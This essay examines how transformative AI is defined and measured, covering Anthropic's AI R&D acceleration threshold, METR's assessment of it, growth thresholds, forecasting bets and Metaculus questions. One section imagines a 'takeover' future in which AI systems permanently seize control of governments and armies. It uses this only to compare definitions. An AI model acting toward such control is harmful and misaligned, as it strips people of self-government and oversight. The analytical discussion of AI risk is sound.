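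People can also do more of a task when it becomes easier. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A reader gave a simple example in a comment on METR researcher Thomas Kwa's essay about what this implies for research productivity. If work other than coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, then code output can at most double, even if coding takes no time. An eightfold increase therefore means that other work originally took no more than an eighth of the time, that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now produce code that needs less thought and is probably less valuable. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

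### What would twice as fast mean?

The definition of PASTA gives no amount by which AI must speed up science and technology. Setting one requires a unit for measuring technological progress. This is true even of a simple amount such as a doubling of the rate, which is one of the thresholds used in the essay *Broad Timelines*.

Papers are easy to count, but they differ greatly in value, and researchers can publish one result as three papers. AI makes the problem worse, because a language model can draft a paper in minutes. If the number of papers doubled next year, the most likely explanation would be that papers had become easier to write.

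A patent at least shows that the applicant thought an invention was worth the fee. But companies also file patents to obstruct competitors, and they keep some of their best processes secret because a patent would publish them. A change in the law can raise the number of patents without any increase in invention. AI companies also have good reasons to keep their methods out of patent filings.

Productivity growth is closer to what most people care about, because it reflects inventions that businesses have put to use. But it is whatever growth capital and labour do not explain, so it also includes measurement errors and the effects of recessions, when factories stand half idle. Suppose it averages 1% a year and typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from one year to the next. If AI doubles the average to 2%, the uncertainty in an average over *n* years is about

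1.5 / √*n* percentage points

and it takes nine years of data before the one-point rise is twice as large as this uncertainty. Productivity also responds late, as the J-curve shows, so it loses the main advantage of looking at science in the first place.

Experts can judge quality, and they can do so early. However, they know less about fields other than their own, they may benefit from a particular answer, and they can be badly wrong even about their own work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. Among other problems, the survey was small, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

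Progress is easier to measure within a single field. Biologists can track the cost of sequencing a genome, and farmers can track wheat yields. But there is no agreed way to compare these gains, so a rate of progress for technology as a whole depends on how much weight each field gets.

Another approach is to measure progress against earlier progress. The rate of progress has doubled if one year now brings as much as two years used to. This works for anything with a consistent score, and AI companies have many scores for their own models. But for science as a whole, somebody would have to decide whether the discoveries of 2031 equal those of 2011 and 2012 combined.

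### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies are measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, which is a narrower question. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress as a threshold. Unlike the definition of PASTA, this threshold specifies how large the speedup must be.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

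METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes 2, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic has passed the threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, but further automation could make the estimate too low.

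Whether Anthropic had reached a twofold acceleration could also depend on whether all of the increase in pace counts or only the part due to AI. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level.

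Even people with unusually good information have had trouble saying when Anthropic crossed its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors) quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According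 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR's estimate is still more independent than a company's own because METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

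Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be correct. Under the bottleneck formula, both would hold if the employees' own work made up about 55% of the time that progress takes and waiting for experiments and training runs made up the rest.

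### Work that AI "leads"

Anthropic's other measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that AI "leads" at this level.

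Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges that asking AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

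The share of work that AI does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up the whole. If Claude did 26% of the old work instantly and for free, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. Including the time spent on supervision would lower that figure. Anthropic's actual speed-up might also have been larger, because Claude speeds up tasks that people still lead.

The share can even rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and Claude then does 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Depending on how the index weights tasks, Claude's share could be 35/135, or 26%, although people are as busy as before. Something like this happens at Anthropic. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they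 didn't necessarily save the company four years of work.

The critic's question about the last few per cent also applies to extrapolations of the index. Thezvi quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The projection depends on the remaining tasks being about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks. They may be harder, since people probably gave Claude the most suitable tasks first. Anthropic says Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps.

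OpenAI has used a definition based on what a system can do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern could make research much faster or barely faster, depending on how much time researchers spend on such tasks and how often they have to help it.

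### From AI research to the rest of science

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up because much of it takes place on computers, an experiment can finish in hours, and a benchmark shows whether the result is better. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A biologist studying ageing in elephants has no comparable score to improve and may wait decades for a result.

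*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of publicly available models and reports that their AI R&D abilities are also getting harder to measure. As AI gets better at research, testers increasingly need long, open-ended tasks, which are expensive to write and difficult to mark. These tasks are more like the rest of science, where people often cannot tell for years whether a piece of work was any good.

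A doubling at one AI company also adds very little to science directly. If AI development were 2% of the world's research and all of it became twice as fast, total research output would rise by only 2%. In Karnofsky's loop, the improved AI is then applied to batteries, vaccines and chip factories. METR did not see evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the following 12 months, though it was not confident of this. This gives some support to the part of the loop in which AI improves AI. Evidence for the rest would have to come from other sciences, such as drugs that reach patients sooner or batteries that improve faster than they did in the 2010s.

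## How do the definitions in use differ, and how does the choice change a forecast?

Two people who predict "transformative AI by 2040" may expect changes of very different sizes, even if each is using a published definition. One may be thinking of something like electricity, and the other of something like the whole Industrial Revolution.

### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to separate these meanings in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's definition covers AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, without specifying what counts as radical. Michael Horowitz's covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. By that standard, a chatbot that writes code, translates letters and explains tax law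 is already transformative.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own definition starts from "practically irreversible change", which no group could undo even with the necessary will, knowledge and resources. Getting rid of electricity, for example, would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. But irreversibility alone isn't enough, because much smaller changes can be hard to undo too. The QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878, is also very unlikely to change. They therefore consider how many parts of life a change affects and how extreme it is, and use these to distinguish three levels of change.

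| Level | Change the AI could bring about | Historical examples | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, with a widespread rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that people can instruct in ordinary language, automated decision-making |
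| Radically transformative | Change as broad as this, and extreme enough to radically alter measures of human progress or reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call their middle level "transformative AI", but Karnofsky's use of the term corresponds to their highest level. A forecaster could therefore, without contradiction, give an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2040 in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense and a 20% chance in Karnofsky's.

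At every level, an AI technology only needs the potential to cause the change, so it can qualify before many people use it, as it can under Cotra's condition about full use. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology could have narrowly transformative effects without any technical advance. On that view, narrowly transformative AI already existed when they wrote.

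The levels can help two people notice that they mean different things, but they are less helpful for scoring a forecast, because a judge would still have to decide which aspects of life are "most important" and how much change counts as radical. AI also need not pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without directly leading to a broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought a radical change might come without a smaller one first as a warning.

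### Thresholds for growth and productivity

Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's companion report on explosive growth, set the threshold at gross world product growing more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure but measure it from the previous peak in output. Unlike Cotra's definition, both require the growth to happen. They also define a kind of growth rather than a kind of AI, so very cheap fusion power could in principle satisfy them.

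*Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely, Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, distinguishes "transformative" from "explosive" growth and puts transformative growth well below 30% a year.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) list several other thresholds in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda. These include the investor Vinod Khosla's proposal that AI should be able to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, AI that can replace any remote worker, and Mustafa Suleyman's test of whether AI can turn $10,000 into $1 million within a set time. Khosla's threshold depends on which year's tasks are counted, a problem Karnofsky avoided in 2016 by fixing the year. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors note that machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. Suleyman's test could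 be met by luck, for example through a risky bet on shares.

The draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* says that no single indicator necessarily has a sharp threshold for transformative AI. The finished version appeared in 2025 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. According to the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output that capital and labour do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical average.

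This threshold is much lower than Cotra's. Suppose productivity growth has averaged 1% a year and capital receives a third of all income. In the long run, output per worker then grows 1.5 times as fast as productivity, because a more productive economy also builds more machines. Productivity growth of 3–5% would give

3% × 1.5 = 4.5%

5% × 1.5 = 7.5%

growth in output per worker, compared with Cotra's 20–30% growth in total output. The phrase "at least three to five times" also leaves it unclear whether a fourfold increase is enough. The result depends on the historical average too, since productivity grew much more slowly before 1800 than after.

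A more serious problem is that growth could become explosive without faster productivity growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy with no technological progress, in which AI systems can replace human workers. If a system that does one person's work costs about $15,000 and people save at least 20% of their income, the economy can build AI workers fast enough to grow more than 30% a year. An economist who counted each AI worker as labour or capital would find no increase in total factor productivity. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors probably don't want to exclude this case, because Wladawsky-Berger quotes them as listing more abundant cognitive labour as one way AI could speed up growth. But their threshold may exclude it, depending on how statisticians classify AI.

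Current figures are well short of even the lower multiple. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* considers a lasting rise in annual US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. The new rate would be about one and a half times the old one, or half the lower multiple. After a decade, GDP per head would be 7% higher than it would otherwise have been, which the essay calls substantial but hardly unprecedented.

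*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper, describes three scenarios to 2030. By then, AI has made GDP 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one. The paper describes AI as having "transformative effects" only in the extreme scenario, where growth is 15% a year, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations is unemployed.

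Korinek and his colleagues don't say whether 10% would also be transformative, so 15% can't be treated as the Anthropic Institute's threshold. They also attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Their extreme scenario differs from PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that automates science, because nearly all the extra growth comes from AI doing existing work. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, since physical tasks still hold research back.

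### Defining the AI by its abilities

Economists who want to predict AI's effect on growth have a good reason to leave growth out of the definition. If "transformative AI" means AI that makes growth ten times faster, then transformative AI raises growth by definition.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a 2025 NBER conference that started from what AI can do instead of its effect. The organisers told contributors to assume that AI like Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, meaning millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains and each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The economist Ben Jones argued in his contribution that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would still limit the speed of innovation. Under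 the conference's description, he was explaining why transformative AI might have a modest effect, but AI with an effect that modest would not count as transformative under the definition in the same three economists' research agenda.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a higher standard of ability. It defines transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people, and so automate all human labour "if implemented". Amodei's geniuses would not qualify if they could not do physical work such as washing a patient. Machines that met the standard would still count as transformative if a government banned them entirely. The paper suggests that, with all labour automated, growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which it puts at 20–30% a year. If that is correct, its definition would pick out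 much the same AI as Cotra's, although Cotra's is based on economic growth rather than ability.

Some definitions require AI to have both a certain effect and a certain ability. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes one from the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, an essay collection edited by Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and two other scholars. The AI must bring about an economic transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution but much faster, and it must surpass the most capable people across multiple fields. If the ability is a strict requirement, the definition excludes a large collection of mediocre programs that together transform the economy, a case that Karnofsky and Cotra deliberately included.

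### Three imagined futures

Applying the definitions to three hypothetical futures makes their differences easier to see. In a *boom*, AI makes the world economy grow 15% a year for ten years before growth returns to 3%. In a *takeover*, AI systems gain permanent control of governments and armies, but growth stays at 3%. In a *long rise*, AI keeps world growth at 5% for fifty years.

Suppose also that people in the boom and the long rise already use AI everywhere it is profitable, so Cotra's condition makes no difference. Suppose that the AI in the takeover could not have raised growth much even if people had used it everywhere it was profitable.

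| Definition | Boom | Takeover | Long rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of transformation | Transformative, probably radically | Radically transformative | Transformative, perhaps radically |
| Tenfold faster growth with full use (Bio Anchors) | No | No by the threshold, yes on a broad reading of the footnote | No |
| Growth above 30% in a year | No | No | No |
| Output above 130% of its previous peak | No | No | No |
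| Productivity growth at least three to five times the average | Probably | No | Borderline |
| "Transformative effects", as in the 15% scenario | Yes | Outside the model | Probably not |
| Machines better at every valuable task | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Probably not |

The boom multiplies world output by about four in ten years, compared with a roughly 2.25-fold increase over 80 years in the Industrial Revolution. It still fails Cotra's test, which requires ten times the present growth rate, because 15% is only five times that rate. A boom that fails the test could still leave governments dealing with mass unemployment.

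The long rise looks much less dramatic than the boom, but the economy ends up almost as large. After fifty years, it is about 11.5 times its starting size, compared with about 13 times for the boom, which has ten years of 15% growth followed by forty at 3%. Without AI, fifty years of 3% growth would have made it 4.4 times as large. People who care about how rich their grandchildren will be should therefore value the two futures almost equally, but people who worry about whether institutions can keep up should be much more concerned about the boom. A growth-rate threshold is better suited to the concern about institutions.

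The long rise is borderline under the productivity definition. By the conversion above, 5% output growth with a constant workforce implies productivity growth of about 3.3%, which is more than three times an average of 1% but less than five times. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, productivity growth drops to 2.7%, less than three times the average. The boom easily meets the definition unless most of its growth comes from adding machines, in which case it has the same accounting problem as Erdil and Besiroglu's economy of AI workers.

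The takeover is clearly transformative only when the definition includes effects other than growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's highest level covers it because permanent loss of control would affect nearly every part of life and reverse a trend that most people take for granted, that humans govern themselves. One of Muehlhauser's six measures, the share of people living in a democracy, would fall to zero. Korinek and colleagues explicitly leave catastrophic risks out of their model, which is reasonable for a study of wages and unemployment, but it means their scenarios can't be used to classify the takeover.

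### How far the threshold moves a date

Changing the growth threshold can move a forecast by decades or hardly at all, depending on how suddenly growth accelerates. If world growth is 3% in 2030 and rises by one percentage point a year, it reaches 5% in 2032, 15% in 2042, 20% in 2047 and 30% in 2057. Forecasters who agree on this whole path could still give dates 25 years apart if one uses a 5% threshold and another uses 30%.

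Suppose instead that the growth rate doubles every three years. It still reaches 5% in about 2032, then 15% in 2037 and 30% in 2040, so the gap between the first and last dates shrinks to eight years. If growth jumped from 3% to 40% in a single year, it would cross every threshold in that year. The choice of threshold therefore matters little to a forecaster who expects a sudden change, but one who expects a gradual change needs to state it. If growth levels off at 15%, it never reaches the 30% threshold.

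The difference between potential and measured growth also affects probabilities. Cotra's model gives a 78% chance that somebody can afford to train a transformative model by 2100. By Erdil and Besiroglu's account, Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. If Cotra's transformative model is advanced enough to meet Davidson's condition, multiplying the two figures gives

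0.78 × 0.30 ≈ 0.23

or about a 23% chance of measured growth above 30%. A reader who took Cotra's figure as a forecast of growth would be more than three times as confident as this. The calculation combines two people's judgements, so it isn't a forecast that either of them made. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

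### Was Bio Anchors wrong?

People have used the Bio Anchors median of about 2050 as the date of several different events. Cotra used it for the year when somebody could afford to train a model capable of causing tenfold growth. When Karnofsky summarised the report for general readers, he described transformative AI as AI powerful enough to cause a qualitatively different future, and focused on PASTA. Others have treated 2050 as a date for AGI.

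Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had relied on bad forecasts, citing Cotra's estimate, which he said put the median date for AGI 30 years away. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that researchers there had expected it sooner. In an exercise he ran in 2017, eight people gave median dates for AGI ranging from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. That is 16 years earlier than Cotra's date, but some of the difference may be because Ord asked about AGI and Cotra did not.

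In a more detailed criticism in 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander wrote that an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", since most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thought Cotra was right about a lot, including the importance of computing power, but had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

Alexander relied on a review by John Crox, which used more recent data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Crox put the figure at about 3 times. Her estimate came mainly from a study of image recognition, an easier problem where algorithms had improved more slowly than they later did in frontier AI. She had warned that she had done very little research into this part of the model.

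Effective computation, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At constant rates, the time needed to cover it is

ln(10^12) / ln(3.6) ≈ 22 years

ln(10^12) / ln(10.7) ≈ 12 years

so the correction moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. This leaves out most of Cotra's model, but Crox's fuller calculation has a similar result. Davidson's 2023 update of Bio Anchors had a median of 2043, and with the new figures it gives 2030.

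In a comment on Yudkowsky's post on 25 December 2025, Matthew Barnett defended the original date. His objection applies to both critics, though he was not answering Alexander. Barnett quoted Cotra's definition in full, including the requirement for 20–30% growth. He didn't think events had falsified the report's timelines, and said a median of about 2050 for this specific development was still reasonable. His own median was around 2045.

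Barnett is right that if AGI arrives early but growth takes longer to reach 20–30%, the early arrival alone would not count against Cotra's forecast. But his argument defends her date better than the calculation behind it. Once Cotra has judged how much computation the AI needs, faster algorithmic progress makes the same model affordable sooner, whatever it is called.

Someone who accepts Crox's figures and still expects transformative AI in about 2050 must therefore disagree with another part of the model. They might think that a virtual remote worker isn't enough for tenfold growth, or that developers will be able to afford the computation long before they know how to use it. Slow adoption isn't a sufficient reason, because Cotra's condition assumes full use.

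Cotra's more recent expectations also suggest that her original date of 2050 was too late for the AI itself. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s, AI will probably be better than any human expert at every task that can be done remotely. Such AI would be more capable than the virtual remote worker she imagined in 2020, yet she expects it nearly two decades earlier. She thinks it might control enough robots to make more of itself within another year or two, but she is very uncertain about that.

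Bio Anchors can be useful as a rough upper limit on AI timelines and still have been overconfident about early dates. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* presents it as a bound rather than a precise forecast, and an early arrival would not refute a rough upper limit. But Cotra also published probabilities, and Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the current median.

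Barnett has also given a date for a much lower threshold, US growth above 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers his discussion with Ege Erdil, gives his median as 2035–2040, 5 to 10 years before his date for transformative AI in Cotra's sense. This is a rare case of one person dating two definitions, but the comparison isn't exact, because one forecast is about the United States and the other about the world, and he may have changed his mind between them.

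Erdil's median for the same 5% threshold was 2055–2060, about 20 years later than Barnett's. Both were forecasting the same thing, so the definition can't explain the gap. Erdil doubted that AI would soon master common sense, physical work and acting independently over long periods. In this example, beliefs about AI matter more than the definition, although a change of 5 to 10 years would be enough to alter a funder's plans.

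### AGI by 2030 and more jobs by 2035

Cotra gave 80,000 Hours a more puzzling example from a panel she sat on at DealBook, an event in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists raised their hands. A few questions later, eight of the ten said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. Cotra was in neither group, so if seven panellists raised their hands the first time, at least six of the other nine gave both answers.

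Taken literally, the moderator's definition has extreme consequences. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) imagines 100 million AI systems, each equivalent to a human worker, whose number doubles every year. Suppose they all work in the United States alongside its 165 million human workers, and that labour receives two thirds of income. The effective workforce grows from 265 million to 365 million in the next year, and then to 565 million. Even if capital doesn't grow at all, output rises by

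(365 / 265)^(2/3) − 1 ≈ 24%

in the first year and 34% in the second. The essay argues that capital would also grow, so output would soon be roughly doubling every year. These systems have to do physical work as well as desk work, but that is what "everything humans can do" means.

The panellists' answers were not necessarily contradictory, because both questions were about what was likely. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 55% chance, and thinks there is a 30% chance of more jobs if it arrives and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of more jobs is then

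0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.57

so this person should answer yes to both questions.

AGI might also exist for years while costing more than most employers would pay, or while laws protected existing jobs. Jobs could survive even if AI were cheap, because employers can still hire people if wages are low enough. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which people may keep some work after AGI, but their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of income approaches zero. A forecast of "more jobs" could come true in that world, but it would probably reassure most listeners more than it should.

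Cotra recalls that when she pressed some of the panellists about the apparent conflict, they asked what AGI really meant and said that we already more or less have it, rather than defending themselves in any of these ways. This suggests that they had answered the first question using a much weaker meaning of AGI than the moderator's. Her story is an informal recollection, and she didn't question everyone, so some panellists may have had a consistent view or not thought about how their answers fitted together. But a difference in meaning best explains the answers of those who said AGI was already here.

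The weaker meaning can also affect what people expect to happen later. Cotra thinks many people now see AGI as no big deal because they believe it has already arrived, or soon will, and life is going on much as before. She thinks there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. Someone who calls a current chatbot AGI and sees ordinary economic growth has learned very little about the effects of a machine that could do every job.

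## How do forecasters write questions that can be settled?

The DealBook panellists could mean almost anything by AGI because nobody was going to check their answers. People who bet money or compete for a score need an event that others will later recognise. To forecast AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, forecasters have mostly used a number in official statistics, a set of tests for a machine, a verdict from a group of experts, or a description that each survey respondent interprets individually.

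### A published statistic

In August 2026, five people agreed on the social network X to bet on whether the US economy will soon grow explosively. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per head grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. Growth that fast would count whatever its cause, because the winning condition doesn't mention AI.

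MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. If the chance of fast growth is 20%, neither side has an advantage:

0.2 × $240,000 = 0.8 × $60,000 = $48,000

The terms leave little to judgement. The bettors will compare each quarter's figure from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis with the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession is therefore not enough, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Only humans count in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions cannot reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will rule on disputes, for instance if the bureau abandons the series.

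MacAskill's side could win without anything like an industrial revolution. If AI raised American output per person by 15% in 2030 and then had no further effect, the gain would equal about seven years of ordinary 2% growth. Official figures can also jump for accounting reasons. Ireland's real GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved valuable assets there on paper. A similar jump in the United States is much less likely because it would add roughly $4 trillion to output.

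The side opposing Moll could also lose in a transformed world. If output per head grew by 14% a year for the four years to the end of 2033, it would rise by 69% in total, and Moll's side would still win. It would also technically win if AI took control of the government while growth stayed at 2%.

Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of two similar bets on world growth that Matthew Barnett made in 2023. Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500 that real gross world product would not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by the start of 2043. Ted Sanders staked $4,000 against $1,000 on the same condition, except that Barnett also wins if the world's primary energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak. The energy condition could detect growth in an economy of machines even if statisticians undercount its output. Some definitions are also met if fewer than one billion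 humans remain alive, because otherwise a catastrophe caused by AI would count as a "no".

All three bets have odds of 4 to 1, but these odds are a poor guide to what the bettors believe. Caplan and Barnett tied their stakes to the US stock market because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in the world Barnett expects. Even then, a person might care less about winning money if everyone were rich. Suppose someone values winnings half as much in a world of explosive growth. At 4 to 1, the bet is worth taking only if the chance *p* of fast growth satisfies

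4 × *p* × 0.5 > 1 − *p*

which requires *p* to be above one third, rather than above 20%.

Forecasters on Metaculus risk only their scores. The Metaculus question *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) also compares each year's GDP with that of the highest previous year. In November 2025, the median forecast was January 2055. By February 2026, it had moved to October 2059, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, with a quarter of the probability before August 2038 and a quarter after 2134.

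A much lower threshold barely changes the forecast date. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) has a median of December 2052. One year of 30% growth and nine years of 3% average about 5.4%, so passing 6% would take two years of 30% growth. The forecasters seem to expect little time between the first unusually fast decade and explosive growth. But only 36 people answered the 6% question, and they may not have been the same people who answered the other question.

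### A bundle of tests

A question about an AI system's abilities can be settled long before GDP changes. A Metaculus question about when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) system would be devised and tested originally defined AGI as a single system that could pass four tests, each easy for a typical college-educated person. Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI" and has a harder question about the "first general AI system".

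| Question | Test | Met by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Very probably |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score yes, training condition unclear |
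| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | No demonstration has settled it |
| First general AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No demonstration has settled it |
| First general AI | Average 90% on exam questions across many subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average yes, every subject unclear |
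| First general AI | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably |
| First general AI | Assemble a complicated model car with a robot body | No demonstration has settled it |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to interpret. In "The lorry couldn't pass under the bridge because it was too low", for example, the reader has to work out what was too low. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model scored 87.5% on one large set of these and 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, where the forecasting question had required about 600. Models have improved greatly since then, so these two scores are no longer the obstacle, but outsiders can hardly check how many SAT exams a company's training data contains.

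A single system has to pass all the tests, and it must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress in the game. This excludes four specialised programs behind one menu, and may also exclude a collection of systems like the one Karnofsky imagined for automating science.

The Loebner test has caused the most trouble. The contest no longer runs, so nobody can win its silver medal. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". The question about weakly general AI remained open because it requires only a test of the same type. To decide what counts as the same type, Metaculus's administrators looked at old transcripts, in which judges had given the chatbots Winograd schemas. Judges can also easily expose a machine by asking it for something its developer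 forbids, so a model could fail because of company policy rather than lack of ability.

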